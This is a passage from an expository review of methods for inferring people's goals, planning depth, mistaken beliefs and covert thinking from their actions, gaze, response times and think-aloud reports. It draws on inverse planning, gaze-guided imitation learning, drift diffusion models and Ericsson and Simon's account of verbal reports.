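In the second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their positions from the path of someone who could. The full model did this without any added components, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule. This result is more impressive than the first because a rule tuned to associate movements with ratings might do well on the first task without representing a mind.

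High correlations show that the model's answers match those of human observers, but they cannot show that the observers inferred anyone's mental states correctly, because the triangle had no desires. The experimenters also excluded five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational student would have taken those paths. The method explains behavior as rational, so it has little to offer when behavior is irrational.

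Later work uses inverse planning to infer relationships as well as beliefs. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) represents two people's actions as taken jointly, so that an observer can infer how formal or intimate their relationship is from how they behave toward each other.

### Plans that fail

Under the Boltzmann rule, a mistake is a random slip by a demonstrator who knows how good every route is. But many mistakes happen because the person did not think far enough ahead. In a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems, each key opens one door and then disappears. A player trying to reach the blue gem may use their only key on the nearest door, get closer to the gem, and then find a second door they have no key to open. No good plan for reaching the gem starts with opening the nearest door, even though the gem was the player's goal all along.

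*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the randomness into the planning instead. Its simulated player draws a random limit on how many positions it can examine. It then searches, generally favoring positions where the cost so far plus a rough guess at the distance left is low. When it reaches the limit, it carries out the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

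The observer must now consider plans as well as goals. If p stands for a sequence of partial plans, the posterior becomes

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(p | g) × P(actions | p),

so the plan is a latent variable, like the player's route in the Game of 24. There are far too many plans to list. *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, keeps a limited set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every action it raises the weight of guesses that predicted the action and lowers the rest, and it extends a guessed plan only when the demonstrator has reached the end of it. This saves the observer from having to solve the whole puzzle for every goal in advance.

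In a pilot study, eight people judged which gem a player wanted at several points along ten routes, six of which involved wasted effort or failure. The algorithm's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89. Estimates from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.51, even though that method had access to the routes beforehand. The reason is clear on one route, where a player fetches a key, then turns around to pick up another that is useful only for getting the blue gem. At that point, both the people and the algorithm switched their guess to the blue gem. The standard method still favored the yellow gem, because under the Boltzmann rule an agent quite often undoes its own steps by accident.

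Agreement with eight people is limited evidence, but the simulated players had known goals, so the algorithm's inferences could also be checked directly. Three-quarters of the way along a route, the algorithm ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The standard method did no better than guessing unless it could see the routes in advance, in which case it reached 80%. So the new planner's main advantages here were speed and a closer match to human judgment.

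Inference can be less accurate when the observer assumes the wrong planner. In a task where players stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the algorithm identified the word 87% of the time when the player estimated distances the way the observer assumed. Accuracy fell to 43% when the player used a cruder estimate that only counted the unmet parts of the goal, partly because the players' behavior became more erratic and harder for any observer to interpret. With five real people, whose way of planning nobody knew, accuracy was 73%.

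The algorithm infers which plan a player had, but not the player's general persistence or carelessness, which the modeler sets beforehand. Researchers still use it this way. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) applies the algorithm to model observers in four experiments. It fixes every parameter in advance and fits none of them to human behavior.

### Estimating how long someone searched

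*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers how much an agent plans. In the motivating example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the route is just as long but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann rule cannot explain this change because it uses only the true value of each option and ignores the effort needed to discover that value.

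Their model assumes a particular search algorithm and treats the number of steps it ran for, k, as a latent variable:

P(a | s) = Σ P(k) × P(a | s, R, k),

where R is the reward and the probabilities P(k) may differ between people or groups. Fitting this would normally mean running the algorithm again for every possible k. Jacob and colleagues avoid the expense by using *anytime* algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they stop. One long run then supplies the answers for all the shorter ones.

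They tried this in three settings. The first was navigation in mazes with five exits, where the demonstrators were five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model predicted 44% of their next moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's noise parameter was about the same for all five agents. This is a best case, though, because the agents ran the same algorithm that the model assumed.

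To study communication, Jacob and colleagues used records of a game in which a speaker sees three colors and must describe one so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the colors are purplish, "purple" doesn't distinguish between them, so a careful speaker considers how the listener will interpret each word. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning. According to the inferred budgets, speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest games, and the least successful players simply named the color. However, inferring budgets did not noticeably improve prediction. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the intended color 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model without such reasoning. With games grouped by difficulty, it was slightly less accurate than both.

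The results were similar in chess, where the assumed algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search. It examines promising continuations one position at a time and revises its estimate of each move as it goes. A network trained only to imitate players predicted 42.1% of human moves, and adding search with inferred budgets raised this to 44.2%. A rival model that instead varied how closely the search stuck to typical human moves reached 43.8%. These differences are small, but the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games that allowed more time per move.

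The link with playing time is the best evidence that the budget measures actual planning effort, since people with more time presumably do think for longer. The link with skill is harder to interpret because Jacob and colleagues modeled every player as evaluating positions in the same way. If a strong player recognizes good positions at a glance, the model can only represent this as a longer search.

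How far ahead people plan also varies from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues modeled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They trained a separate policy for each planning depth, all with the same reward, and then estimated the probability of each depth in each situation. On new episodes, their method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight. Letting the depth vary within an episode also worked better than fixing it. Near a vehicle, the method gave more weight to shallow planning for pedestrians and to deep planning for drivers.

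Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaire results. Drivers whose depth shifted more near other cars scored higher on a measure of impulsive action, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task performance. But the shift in depth on the highway was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model from different random starting points, so the correlation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

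### When a shallow and a deep planner make the same move

Different combinations of goal and planning depth can explain the same action. Suppose a demonstrator is in a corridor with a coin three squares to the right. A chest lies one square beyond the coin, but behind a wall, and the only way to reach it is a long detour that starts to the left. A deep planner who wants the chest takes the wall into account and steps left. A shallow planner who wants the chest looks one step ahead, judges the remaining distance as if the wall were not there, and steps right. A demonstrator who wants the coin would also step right.

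A deep planner who wants the coin goes right, and so does a shallow planner who wants the chest, because each step right seems to bring the chest closer. Both estimate that a step right is 2 units better than a step left, so with β = 1 each steps right with probability 0.88. The same holds for the second and third steps, so after all three the observer has learned nothing about which planner they are watching.

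An observer who assumes that everyone plans deeply will not notice the difficulty. A deep planner who wanted the chest would have gone left, so each step right multiplies the odds in favor of the coin by 7.4. After three steps, this observer is 99.8% sure that the demonstrator wants the coin. If the observer instead allows for both depths and both goals, and starts with all four combinations equally likely, the probability that the demonstrator wants the coin is only 67%. This is because three of the four combinations predict the steps equally well, and two of those three involve the coin.

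The next observation may reveal the demonstrator's goal, since someone who wants the coin will pick it up and someone who wants the chest will leave it. The observer could also change the layout. If the coin is now three squares to the left and the same demonstrator starts again from the middle, a step left raises the probability that the demonstrator wants the coin to 94%. After a step right, the most likely candidate is the shallow planner who wants the chest, at 79%.

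Neither observation shows how deeply a coin-seeker plans. The path to the coin is clear in both, so deep and shallow planners behave alike. To learn about planning depth, the observer has to put an obstacle in the way.

Dubey and colleagues studied how to choose a revealing task. In their simulations, an agent pays to uncover hidden rewards on a branching tree and then picks a path through it. The agent looks one, two or three levels ahead, and an observer must infer which. On a two-level tree, even an ideal Bayesian observer was right only a third of the time, no better than guessing. On a five-level tree, it was right 69% of the time. More data from the small tree would not have helped, because the three kinds of agent behaved identically on it.

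Timing could help too, if deep planners pause for longer before the first step, but that requires a record of more than the actions.

### Planning well for the wrong task

A demonstrator can also go wrong by planning carefully for a task that differs from the real one. *Inverse rational control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tries to infer the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about the task. It was designed for neuroscience experiments, where animals often behave in ways that look inefficient to the experimenter but may make sense given the animals' beliefs.

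They tested the method on a simulated forager with two feeding boxes. Food comes and goes in each box, and a colored light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. Walking between the boxes and pressing a button to open one both take effort. The forager chose its actions nearly optimally given its understanding of the task, but it assumed that food appeared more often than it really did and vanished twice as fast. From 5,000 time steps of lights and actions, the method jointly estimated the forager's assumptions and how heavily it weighed each kind of effort against food. The method alternated between inferring what the forager probably believed at each moment, given the current estimates, and adjusting those estimates to make the observed actions more probable.

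The estimates were close but not exact. They overstated how often the forager expected food to be available, which on its own would have meant opening the boxes more often, but they also overstated the cost of pressing the button, which offset the first error. A second simulated forager built from these estimates behaved almost exactly like the first. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors. Still, an error about costs can mask an error about beliefs, even when the modeler has the right kind of planner.

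*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended the method to continuous movement. The agents were again simulated, and had to steer toward a briefly visible firefly.

Studies of real animals have brought in other evidence. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) used neural recordings from macaques operating a brain–machine interface. They found that a mismatch between the monkeys' internal model of the interface and how it actually worked explained about 65% of the monkeys' movement errors. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a check that needs only behavior. The experimenters told human players which of two objectives to pursue and confirmed that they could identify the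 objective from the players' movements. They then applied the same test to monkeys, which can't be told which objective to pursue.

### Inferring a program from a few demonstrations

All these methods choose from a list of goals or adjust a fixed set of parameters. A person who shows a robot how to tidy a kitchen may have a more complicated intention, such as standing the utensils upright in a pot, in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such an intention as a short computer program. Given a scene, the program picks out the relevant objects and lists the goals, their order, and any constraints on the movement. A separate planner then computes the arm's movements.

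Nobody can list every possible program, so a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes candidates based on one to three demonstrations. The planner scores each candidate by how reasonable it would make the demonstrator's behavior. The vision-language model then uses the scores and notes on what went wrong to propose better candidates.

The scoring uses the Boltzmann rule twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the detailed movement. It also compares the demonstrated strategy with alternatives the demonstrator could have used, because a detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. A further adjustment favors precise explanations. Suppose someone places a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright the whole way. "Put the mug on the coaster" fits, but if few of the easy ways to do that keep the mug upright, the explanation that includes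 keeping it upright should score higher.

Zandonati and colleagues first tried the method on simple two-dimensional puzzles. After three demonstrations of a spatial task, the inferred program succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. Success was lower on tasks involving conditions (24%) or counting (14%). They then tested the method on a real robot arm with four long tidying and sorting tasks. One demonstration was enough to recover the intention in three of the four. In new scenes with different objects, the planned behavior was correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was only 10%, a large difference, although four tasks is a small sample.

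The robot has learned something much more useful than a clone has, since it can use its own planner to find new movements for a new kitchen. The program records what the demonstrator wanted and which constraints mattered, but not how the demonstrator worked out what to do.

### What the modeler supplies

In each of these methods, the researchers specify the planner before inference begins. Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players run a tree search, then inferred its length from the data. Wu and colleagues assumed that the forager plans almost optimally, then inferred the forager's assumptions and costs. The observer therefore recovers parameter values for an assumed planner or, in Zandonati and colleagues' method, a program to feed into one.

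A close fit does not confirm the assumption. Daptardar and colleagues note that their method always returns the best available rational explanation, whether or not a real animal's behavior belongs to the family of explanations they considered. In the road-crossing and driving tasks, behavior cloning predicted 69% and 79% of people's actions, several percentage points more than the planner with variable depth, so people's behavior has regularities that this planner misses. Cloning does not identify those regularities. Kim and colleagues describe their inferred depth as only a proxy for foresight, and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should make the depth fall.

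Modelers can compare several planners, as Baker and colleagues did when they removed beliefs or costs from theirs, but this can only show which of the tested planners is best. Baker and colleagues claim that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other in the way their model describes. They do not claim that people consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once, as the program does, and suggest that an observer might instead settle on the desires first and then work out the beliefs.

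Estimates of planning effort can be wrong if the model assumes the wrong kind of search. In the Game of 24, a modeler could assume that players search forward from the four numbers, treat the number of combinations they try as a latent budget, and estimate it from their answers. The estimated budgets might well be higher for better players and for longer time limits. But if a player started from 4 × 6 and worked backward, the method would still estimate the length of a forward search, even though the player never did one.

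## Inferring attention and deliberation from gaze and timing

An observer with an eye tracker and a clock can record how a Game of 24 player's eyes move across the numbers and how much time passes between key presses. These records contain evidence about steps that don't appear in the final answer, but the observer needs assumptions to interpret them.

*Overt attention* means pointing the eyes or another sense organ at something. *Covert attention* means concentrating on something without looking at it, such as a car at the edge of vision or a number held in memory. Eye tracking measures only overt attention. For example, a player who has decided to use 4 × 6 and is trying to make the 6 can't look at it, because there is no 6 on the screen.

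In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat a player's look at something as a sign that it matters to the player, but they conclude nothing when the player doesn't look. In their example from the video game Breakout, a program that played well relied on more of the screen than a person would be expected to look at.

### Braking because the brake light is on

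Behavior cloning learns which situations go with which actions, but not which features of a situation caused the action. Suppose an engineer trains a clone on video from inside a human driver's car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone can predict the recorded braking very well from this light alone. But when the clone drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a clone that waits for the light will run a red traffic light. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adapts the example from a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine.

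To define the problem, they divide the features of a scene into causal factors *s*, such as the traffic signal, and confounding factors *t*, such as the dashboard light. A policy is robust if changing the confounding factors makes no difference to what it does:

P(a | do(s, t)) = P(a | do(s, t′)).

Here "do" means that someone sets the factors deliberately instead of just observing them. The recorded drives can't show whether a clone is robust, because the light and the braking always change together.

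Gaze can help separate the causes of an expert's actions from confounding factors. A driver deciding whether to brake looks at the traffic signal and has little reason to look at the dashboard light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that if gaze never depends on the confounding factors, a policy that uses only the information in the gaze is robust. They acknowledge that this is an ideal case. Experts sometimes get distracted, and a robust policy can still be useless, like one that always takes the same action. In practice, they train the clone to match the expert's actions and gaze together.

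### How a gaze loss works

Saran and colleagues published an early example of this approach in 2020. They trained *convolutional networks* to play Atari games from recordings of human players. These networks scan an image for patterns and produce a grid showing how strongly each part of the image activates the network. During training, a *loss* measures how badly the network is doing, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce it.

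For every frame of the game, the method starts with a gaze map g, a grid of numbers that add up to 1 and are largest where a player would look. Saran and colleagues generated these maps with a separate network trained on real eye movements. They then combined the clone's final activations into a single grid and rescaled it to add up to 1 as well, giving a map f. The gaze loss compares the two maps cell by cell:

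G = Σ g log(g / f).

A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. The total loss for a frame combines this with the ordinary loss for behavior cloning:

L = −(1 − α) log π(a | s) + αG,

where α sets how much the gaze counts. The finished program needs no eye tracker, because gaze affects only its training.

Suppose the image has four cells and the player divides their gaze equally between the ball and the paddle. If the network divides its activity the same way, G is 0. If it spreads its activity evenly over all four cells, G is 0.69. If it puts 97% of its activity on the ball and 1% on each of the other cells, G is about 1.6. The loss therefore penalizes the network most for missing something the player looked at.

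Saran and colleagues chose this formula so that the network could still use parts of the image the player did not look at. Cells with no gaze drop out of the sum, but activity in them leaves less for the other cells because the activations must add up to 1. This is why the network with evenly spread activations still incurs a loss.

With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, the gaze loss improved the clone's score in 19 of 20 games, by 95% on average. The team also tested for causal confusion by printing the player's previous action on each frame, which can lead a clone to simply repeat that action. Scores fell by 48% on average for ordinary clones and by 34% for clones trained with gaze, so most of the problem remained even with gaze.

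The gains were much smaller on other recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new demonstrations of 15 Atari games and found that the 2020 loss improved scores by only 1.4% on average, or 0.8% when the previous action was visible. They collected new data because ordinary cloning had performed poorly on the older recordings, possibly because the players were not very good. The 2020 gains may have been large partly because those weak clones had so much room to improve.

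The proposed loss, which also discourages activity where the player is not looking, improved scores by 13% in the normal games and by 27% when the previous action was visible, though it did not help in every game. In a driving simulator, on tasks chosen for their risk of causal confusion, the loss improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

### Gaze-guided robots

Researchers have also used gaze to train machines that move through a three-dimensional world. In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated drone to predict both a pilot's controls and where the pilot was looking. It found its target, a truck in a forest, more often than a drone trained on the controls alone.

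*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a gaze loss like that of Saran and colleagues to train a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by operating a real robot while watching its camera feed on a screen. An eye tracker recorded where on the image they looked.

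The researchers tested the model on 18 of these tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Training with gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. Every task improved, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. In half of the attempts, the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distracting ones. The gain in these altered scenes was 10 points, compared with 11 in familiar scenes. If gaze helped mainly by steering the robot away from misleading details, the gain should have been larger in the altered scenes.

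Comparisons on six of the tasks suggest where the improvement came from:

| Training target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention to the whole image | 49.5% |
| The center of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze estimated by software | 67.2% |
| The operators' recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Estimated gaze provided 7.7 of the 14 points gained, without any information about where the operators looked. Pani and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated benchmark, using gaze from people who watched the demonstrations rather than those who performed them, and success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what people generally look at during a task, which is useful for training a robot but is weak evidence of how a particular demonstrator was thinking.

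*Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) reports that the device people use to give a demonstration changes where they look, which affects how well robots learn from their gaze. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), the user's gaze continues to guide the robot after training, so the robot can respond to what the user wants while it works.

### Looking at one thing while thinking of another

Suppose a driver passes a sign warning of a school ahead and slows down ten seconds later, when the sign is out of view and the driver is looking at an empty stretch of road. The gaze map marks the empty road, so training on this frame encourages the clone to rely on a part of the image that gives no reason to slow down. Banayeeanzade and colleagues try to allow for short-term memory by adding gaze from neighboring frames to each map, giving more distant frames less weight. In their driving experiments,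 a glance has only about 1% of its original weight after 20 frames, so a glance at the sign ten seconds earlier would add almost nothing to the map.

The outcome may be better if the relevant object is still visible. Suppose the driver is looking at a pedestrian but brakes for a cyclist at the edge of their vision. If the gaze loss has a small weight, the clone can still learn from the driver's actions that cyclists matter. A large weight would teach the clone to ignore the cyclist. Pani and colleagues found that gaze helped only when it had a very small weight. Average success on the six tasks was 59.5% without gaze and 73.5% with a gaze weight of 0.001, but it fell to 58.0% with a weight of 0.01 and 38.0% with a weight of 10. Covert attention may partly explain this, but a heavily weighted gaze loss could also do harm by interfering with learning the actions.

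Gaze can also make causal confusion worse. If the driver glances at the dashboard light while braking, the gaze map will mark the light, which the clone should ignore. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded recordings in which the demonstrator was distracted, but that works only if someone notices the distraction.

Even when people look at what they are thinking about, their gaze shows only where it is. In the machine-repair example, an eye tracker could show that the expert looked at the warning light, but not whether its flashing or its color mattered. Likewise, a Game of 24 player who looks from 13 to 9 may be trying out differences, or may already know that they need a 4 and be checking whether these numbers make one.

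### A strong preference or a careless choice

Thinking takes time wherever the eyes are pointing, so response times can provide evidence about covert processes too. The *drift diffusion model* is a standard account of how long people take to choose between two options. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The running total x starts at zero and changes according to

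dx = v dt + dW,

where v is the *drift*, the average rate at which the evidence builds up in favor of the preferred option, and dW is random noise of unit size. The person chooses the preferred option if x reaches +a, and the other option if it reaches −a. A stronger preference means a larger v. A more careful person has a larger a, because they require more evidence before choosing.

The mean decision time is

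(a / v) tanh(av),

and the probability of choosing the preferred option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)). The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as av increases, so when av is large the time is close to a/v, the distance to the bound divided by the speed. When there is no preference, v is zero and the mean time is a².

Very different people can take about the same time to choose:

| Chooser | v | a | Mean time | Chooses the preferred option |
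|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, careful | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Weak preference, careless | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 67% |
| No preference, careless | 0 | 0.69 | 0.48 | No preferred option |

An observer who sees one quick choice can't tell whether the person had a strong preference or just didn't take much care, but repeated choices help. If the person decides afresh each time, someone with the strong preference will choose the preferred option ten times in a row with probability 0.83, while the careless person with the weak preference will do so with probability 0.018. Ten identical choices therefore multiply the odds of the strong preference by about 47.

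### Inferring preferences from response times

Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, proposed that people interpret each other's hesitations as if they were running this model backward. If u_A and u_B are the values someone places on two items, the drift is proportional to u_A − u_B. An observer who sees the person choose A after time t can apply Bayes' rule:

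P(u_A, u_B | A, t) ∝ P(u_A) × P(u_B) × P(A, t | u_A − u_B).

In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item. Each extra second lowered the rating by nearly 3 points on a 50-point scale, in line with the model. About a tenth of the participants ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

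The second experiment tested a more complicated inference. The person in the videos chose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds. The choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but the longer hesitation suggests that C was closer to A in appeal. When asked whether the person would choose B or C, participants leaned toward C, moving a slider an average of 8 points from the middle, out of a possible 50. They moved it 22 to 25 points in other trials where the choices alone were enough to determine the answer. So people use timing, but they rely on it less than on choices.

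Gates and colleagues then told participants whether the person was feeling careful or careless. According to the model, a quick choice should suggest a strong preference if the person is careful, since weak evidence would seldom reach a high bound so quickly. If the person is careless, a quick choice is a much weaker sign of one. Participants took this information into account. The experimenters thus resolved the ambiguity in the table above by telling participants something about the person that they could not learn from the response time.

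The researchers set the length of each choice in the videos in advance. As in the inverse planning studies, the results show how observers reason but not whether they are right about anyone's preferences.

### Explaining a pause by the effort a problem needs

Marlene Berke and Julian Jara-Ettinger applied similar reasoning to thinking itself. In what they called *inverse reasoning*, an observer explains someone's pauses by working out how much thinking the problem required. *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* introduced the approach with an agent that paused while finding its way through a maze.

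In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues developed it further using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocking cars aside on a small grid to let a red car out. Participants watched videos in which a character called Alex looked at a puzzle, paused, said "Got it!" and showed the solution. They knew Alex sometimes daydreamed, and judged how much of the pause was daydreaming.

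The model assumes that people spend mental effort rationally, which here means thinking first about the moves that look easiest. It starts from the goal of moving the red car out. If other cars are in the way, moving them becomes a subgoal, and so on. The model estimates the cost of a move m as

C(m) = 1 + Σ C(b) + k,

where the sum covers every blockage b that the player must clear first, and k is 1 if the move would obstruct a later step in the plan and 0 otherwise. The cost of clearing a blockage is the cost of the cheapest move that clears it. Because the model usually, but not always, picks the cheapest option, it produces a range of possible solving efforts for each puzzle.

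The model converts effort into time at about 1.8 seconds of thinking per move, a rate the researchers estimated from five people solving puzzles in their heads. If Alex pauses for 30 seconds over a puzzle that should take 5 moves of thinking, thinking accounts for only about 9 seconds, and daydreaming is a good explanation for the rest. If the puzzle should take 15 moves, thinking accounts for about 27 seconds, which leaves little to explain.

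The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with participants' average judgments across 36 videos. Predictions based only on the number of moves in the displayed solution reached 0.67. A model that searched through possible moves without favoring the easiest ones reached 0.84. Most of the model's success therefore comes from estimating how much thinking a puzzle requires, while assuming that Alex thinks efficiently adds a smaller improvement.

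In another experiment, Alex had seen the puzzles before, and participants judged how much of the solution Alex remembered. The same model of thinking had a correlation of 0.90 with their judgments, compared with 0.76 for the less selective search and 0.23 for the number of moves. But participants in both experiments knew which two explanations to consider. Outside the laboratory, someone might also pause because they were checking their answer or had misread the problem.

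Observers might estimate a puzzle's difficulty by solving it themselves. In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues asked 300 people to judge Alex's pauses and then timed them on similar puzzles. All but six said they had tried to solve Alex's puzzles in their heads. Their solving times had almost no correlation with their judgments (0.02). If they had assumed that Alex thought at their own speed, faster solvers should have attributed more of the pauses to daydreaming. People therefore seem able to correct for their own speed.

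### What children infer from quick answers

Richardson and Keil (2022), in *Thinking takes time*, found that children also use response time to infer how someone reached an answer. In their first experiment, 90 children aged 5 to 10 watched characters study a difficult route-finding puzzle and signal after 3 or 20 seconds that they knew the answer. The children tended to judge that the quick characters were remembering the answer and the slow ones were working it out. The 5- and 6-year-olds did no better than chance when the researchers analyzed each age separately. In a variation, one character could cheat by seeing the answer inside a pair of goggles, and 71% of the children aged 5 to 7 and 84% of the older ones attributed a 3-second answer to that character.

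In the second experiment, the characters had never seen the puzzles before, and children expected the quick answers to be wrong, but the younger group did not reliably distinguish quick from slow answers. In the third, children aged 6 to 8 guessed whether a character had received an easy or a hard puzzle, and chose the easy one more often when the answer came quickly.

These inferences depend on knowing how fast the other person can think. Richardson and Keil illustrate this with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can find how far the fly travels slowly, by adding up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, or quickly, by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. When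 von Neumann answered immediately, a colleague assumed that he knew the trick, but he replied that he had summed the series. The colleague inferred the wrong method because he assumed that von Neumann would need as long as most people to sum the series.

### Pauses do not come with labels

Observers in the experiments on pauses so far were told which explanations were possible, but a researcher with a log of key presses has no such list. *Combining Heavy-Tailed Keystroke Dynamics with Eye Tracking Reveals Temporal Flexibility* (Dinc, Kieser and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 131,718 intervals between keystrokes from 55 university students typing answers to six physics problems. Three overlapping groups summarized the intervals well, with typical lengths of about 0.16, 0.48 and 1.7 seconds.

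Dinc and colleagues consider whether these intervals are the times needed to move the fingers, find a word and plan what to write, but warn that they do not establish three separate mental processes. A statistical model with four groups fitted the combined data better, but they chose three because that more simply described most students' answers to individual problems. The groups also overlap, so a half-second pause could belong to more than one. Even a clearly separate group could contain pauses from several processes that take the same time.

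Eye tracking showed that during the shortest pauses, students spent 84% of their recorded viewing time on the box where they were typing and 3% on the problem's diagram. During pauses longer than about 17 seconds, the figures were 23% and 51%. This makes it likely that students often use long pauses to get information from the diagram. But a student who looks at the diagram for 20 seconds might also be trying to remember a formula that it doesn't show.

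## What think-aloud reports reveal about a demonstrator's thinking

Timing and gaze can suggest that someone is thinking hard, but they provide little evidence of what the person is thinking. The obvious remedy is to ask, though how far to trust the answer depends on when the person gives it and what the question was. A *concurrent report* is what someone says while still working, as when a Game of 24 player mutters "12 minus 4 is 8" before pressing any buttons. A *retrospective report* is what the person says afterward about what they remember thinking. An *explanation of reasons* says why the person did something, and it can come during the task or after it. People can explain a choice without remembering how they made it, because they know what usually leads people to make such choices.

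### What people can say without changing what they think

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of which reports to trust. They treat a report as behavior, like a key press, and ask what process produced it, without assuming that people can observe their own minds. In their account, *short-term memory* holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four, while *long-term memory* holds far more but takes longer to search. People can voice what is in short-term memory but have to retrieve or work out anything else.

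Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may at some point be holding 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say so. Someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls the answer, so there is no intermediate step to report. The theory sorts reports into three levels, according to how much extra work the speaker has to do:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
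| 1 | Voices words or numbers already in mind | Saying "315" while multiplying | None |
| 2 | Puts something nonverbal into words | Describing a pictured shape | Slower, but with the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move | The steps may change |

Ericsson and Simon reviewed experiments that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence. In one from 1973, participants had to discover which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or color, determined the right answer. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who didn't, but took about 50% longer. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs explored the same parts of the problem as 64 silent people, and about as often.

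A third case is harder to interpret. On the first few problems of a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves than silent people, who may have been planning further ahead. However, the people thinking aloud told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group typed their moves into a computer, so thinking aloud may not have caused the extra moves.

Later evidence mostly favors the theory, which Ericsson and Simon expanded into a book, *Protocol Analysis, revised edition*. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, co-authored by Ericsson, that found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behavior. They also cite a 1989 study that did find changes.

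### Why asking for reasons is different

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962 Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith made some players state a reason aloud for each move. These players needed fewer moves on the practice puzzles and did much better on a harder puzzle afterward. A follow-up in 1971 found that players made fewer moves even if they gave the reasons only to themselves, so the improvement came from having to find a reason rather than from speaking.

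Explaining their judgments can change how skilled people make them, too. In an unpublished study that Ericsson and Simon describe, clinical psychologists judged two series of patient profiles. For the second series, an experimenter asked some of them to talk through their judgments and questioned them whenever a profile seemed to need more explanation. These psychologists took two or three times as long as when working silently. Formulas that described how each psychologist weighed the information in the first series also fit the second series less well for those who had been explaining.

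Pupils who give reasons plan more carefully, which a teacher may welcome. But an observer who tries to learn from an expert by asking for a reason at every step may accurately record a procedure the expert doesn't normally use.

The wording of a question can also supply the answer. If a researcher asks a Game of 24 player, "Did you aim for 3 × 8?", the player may say yes simply because the finished solution contains a 3 and an 8. Asking "Did you aim for anything, and if so, what?" is better because the player has to name the target, though the question still suggests that there should have been one. Ericsson and Simon consider the evidence best when the player mentions the target without being asked.

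### Steps that experts leave out

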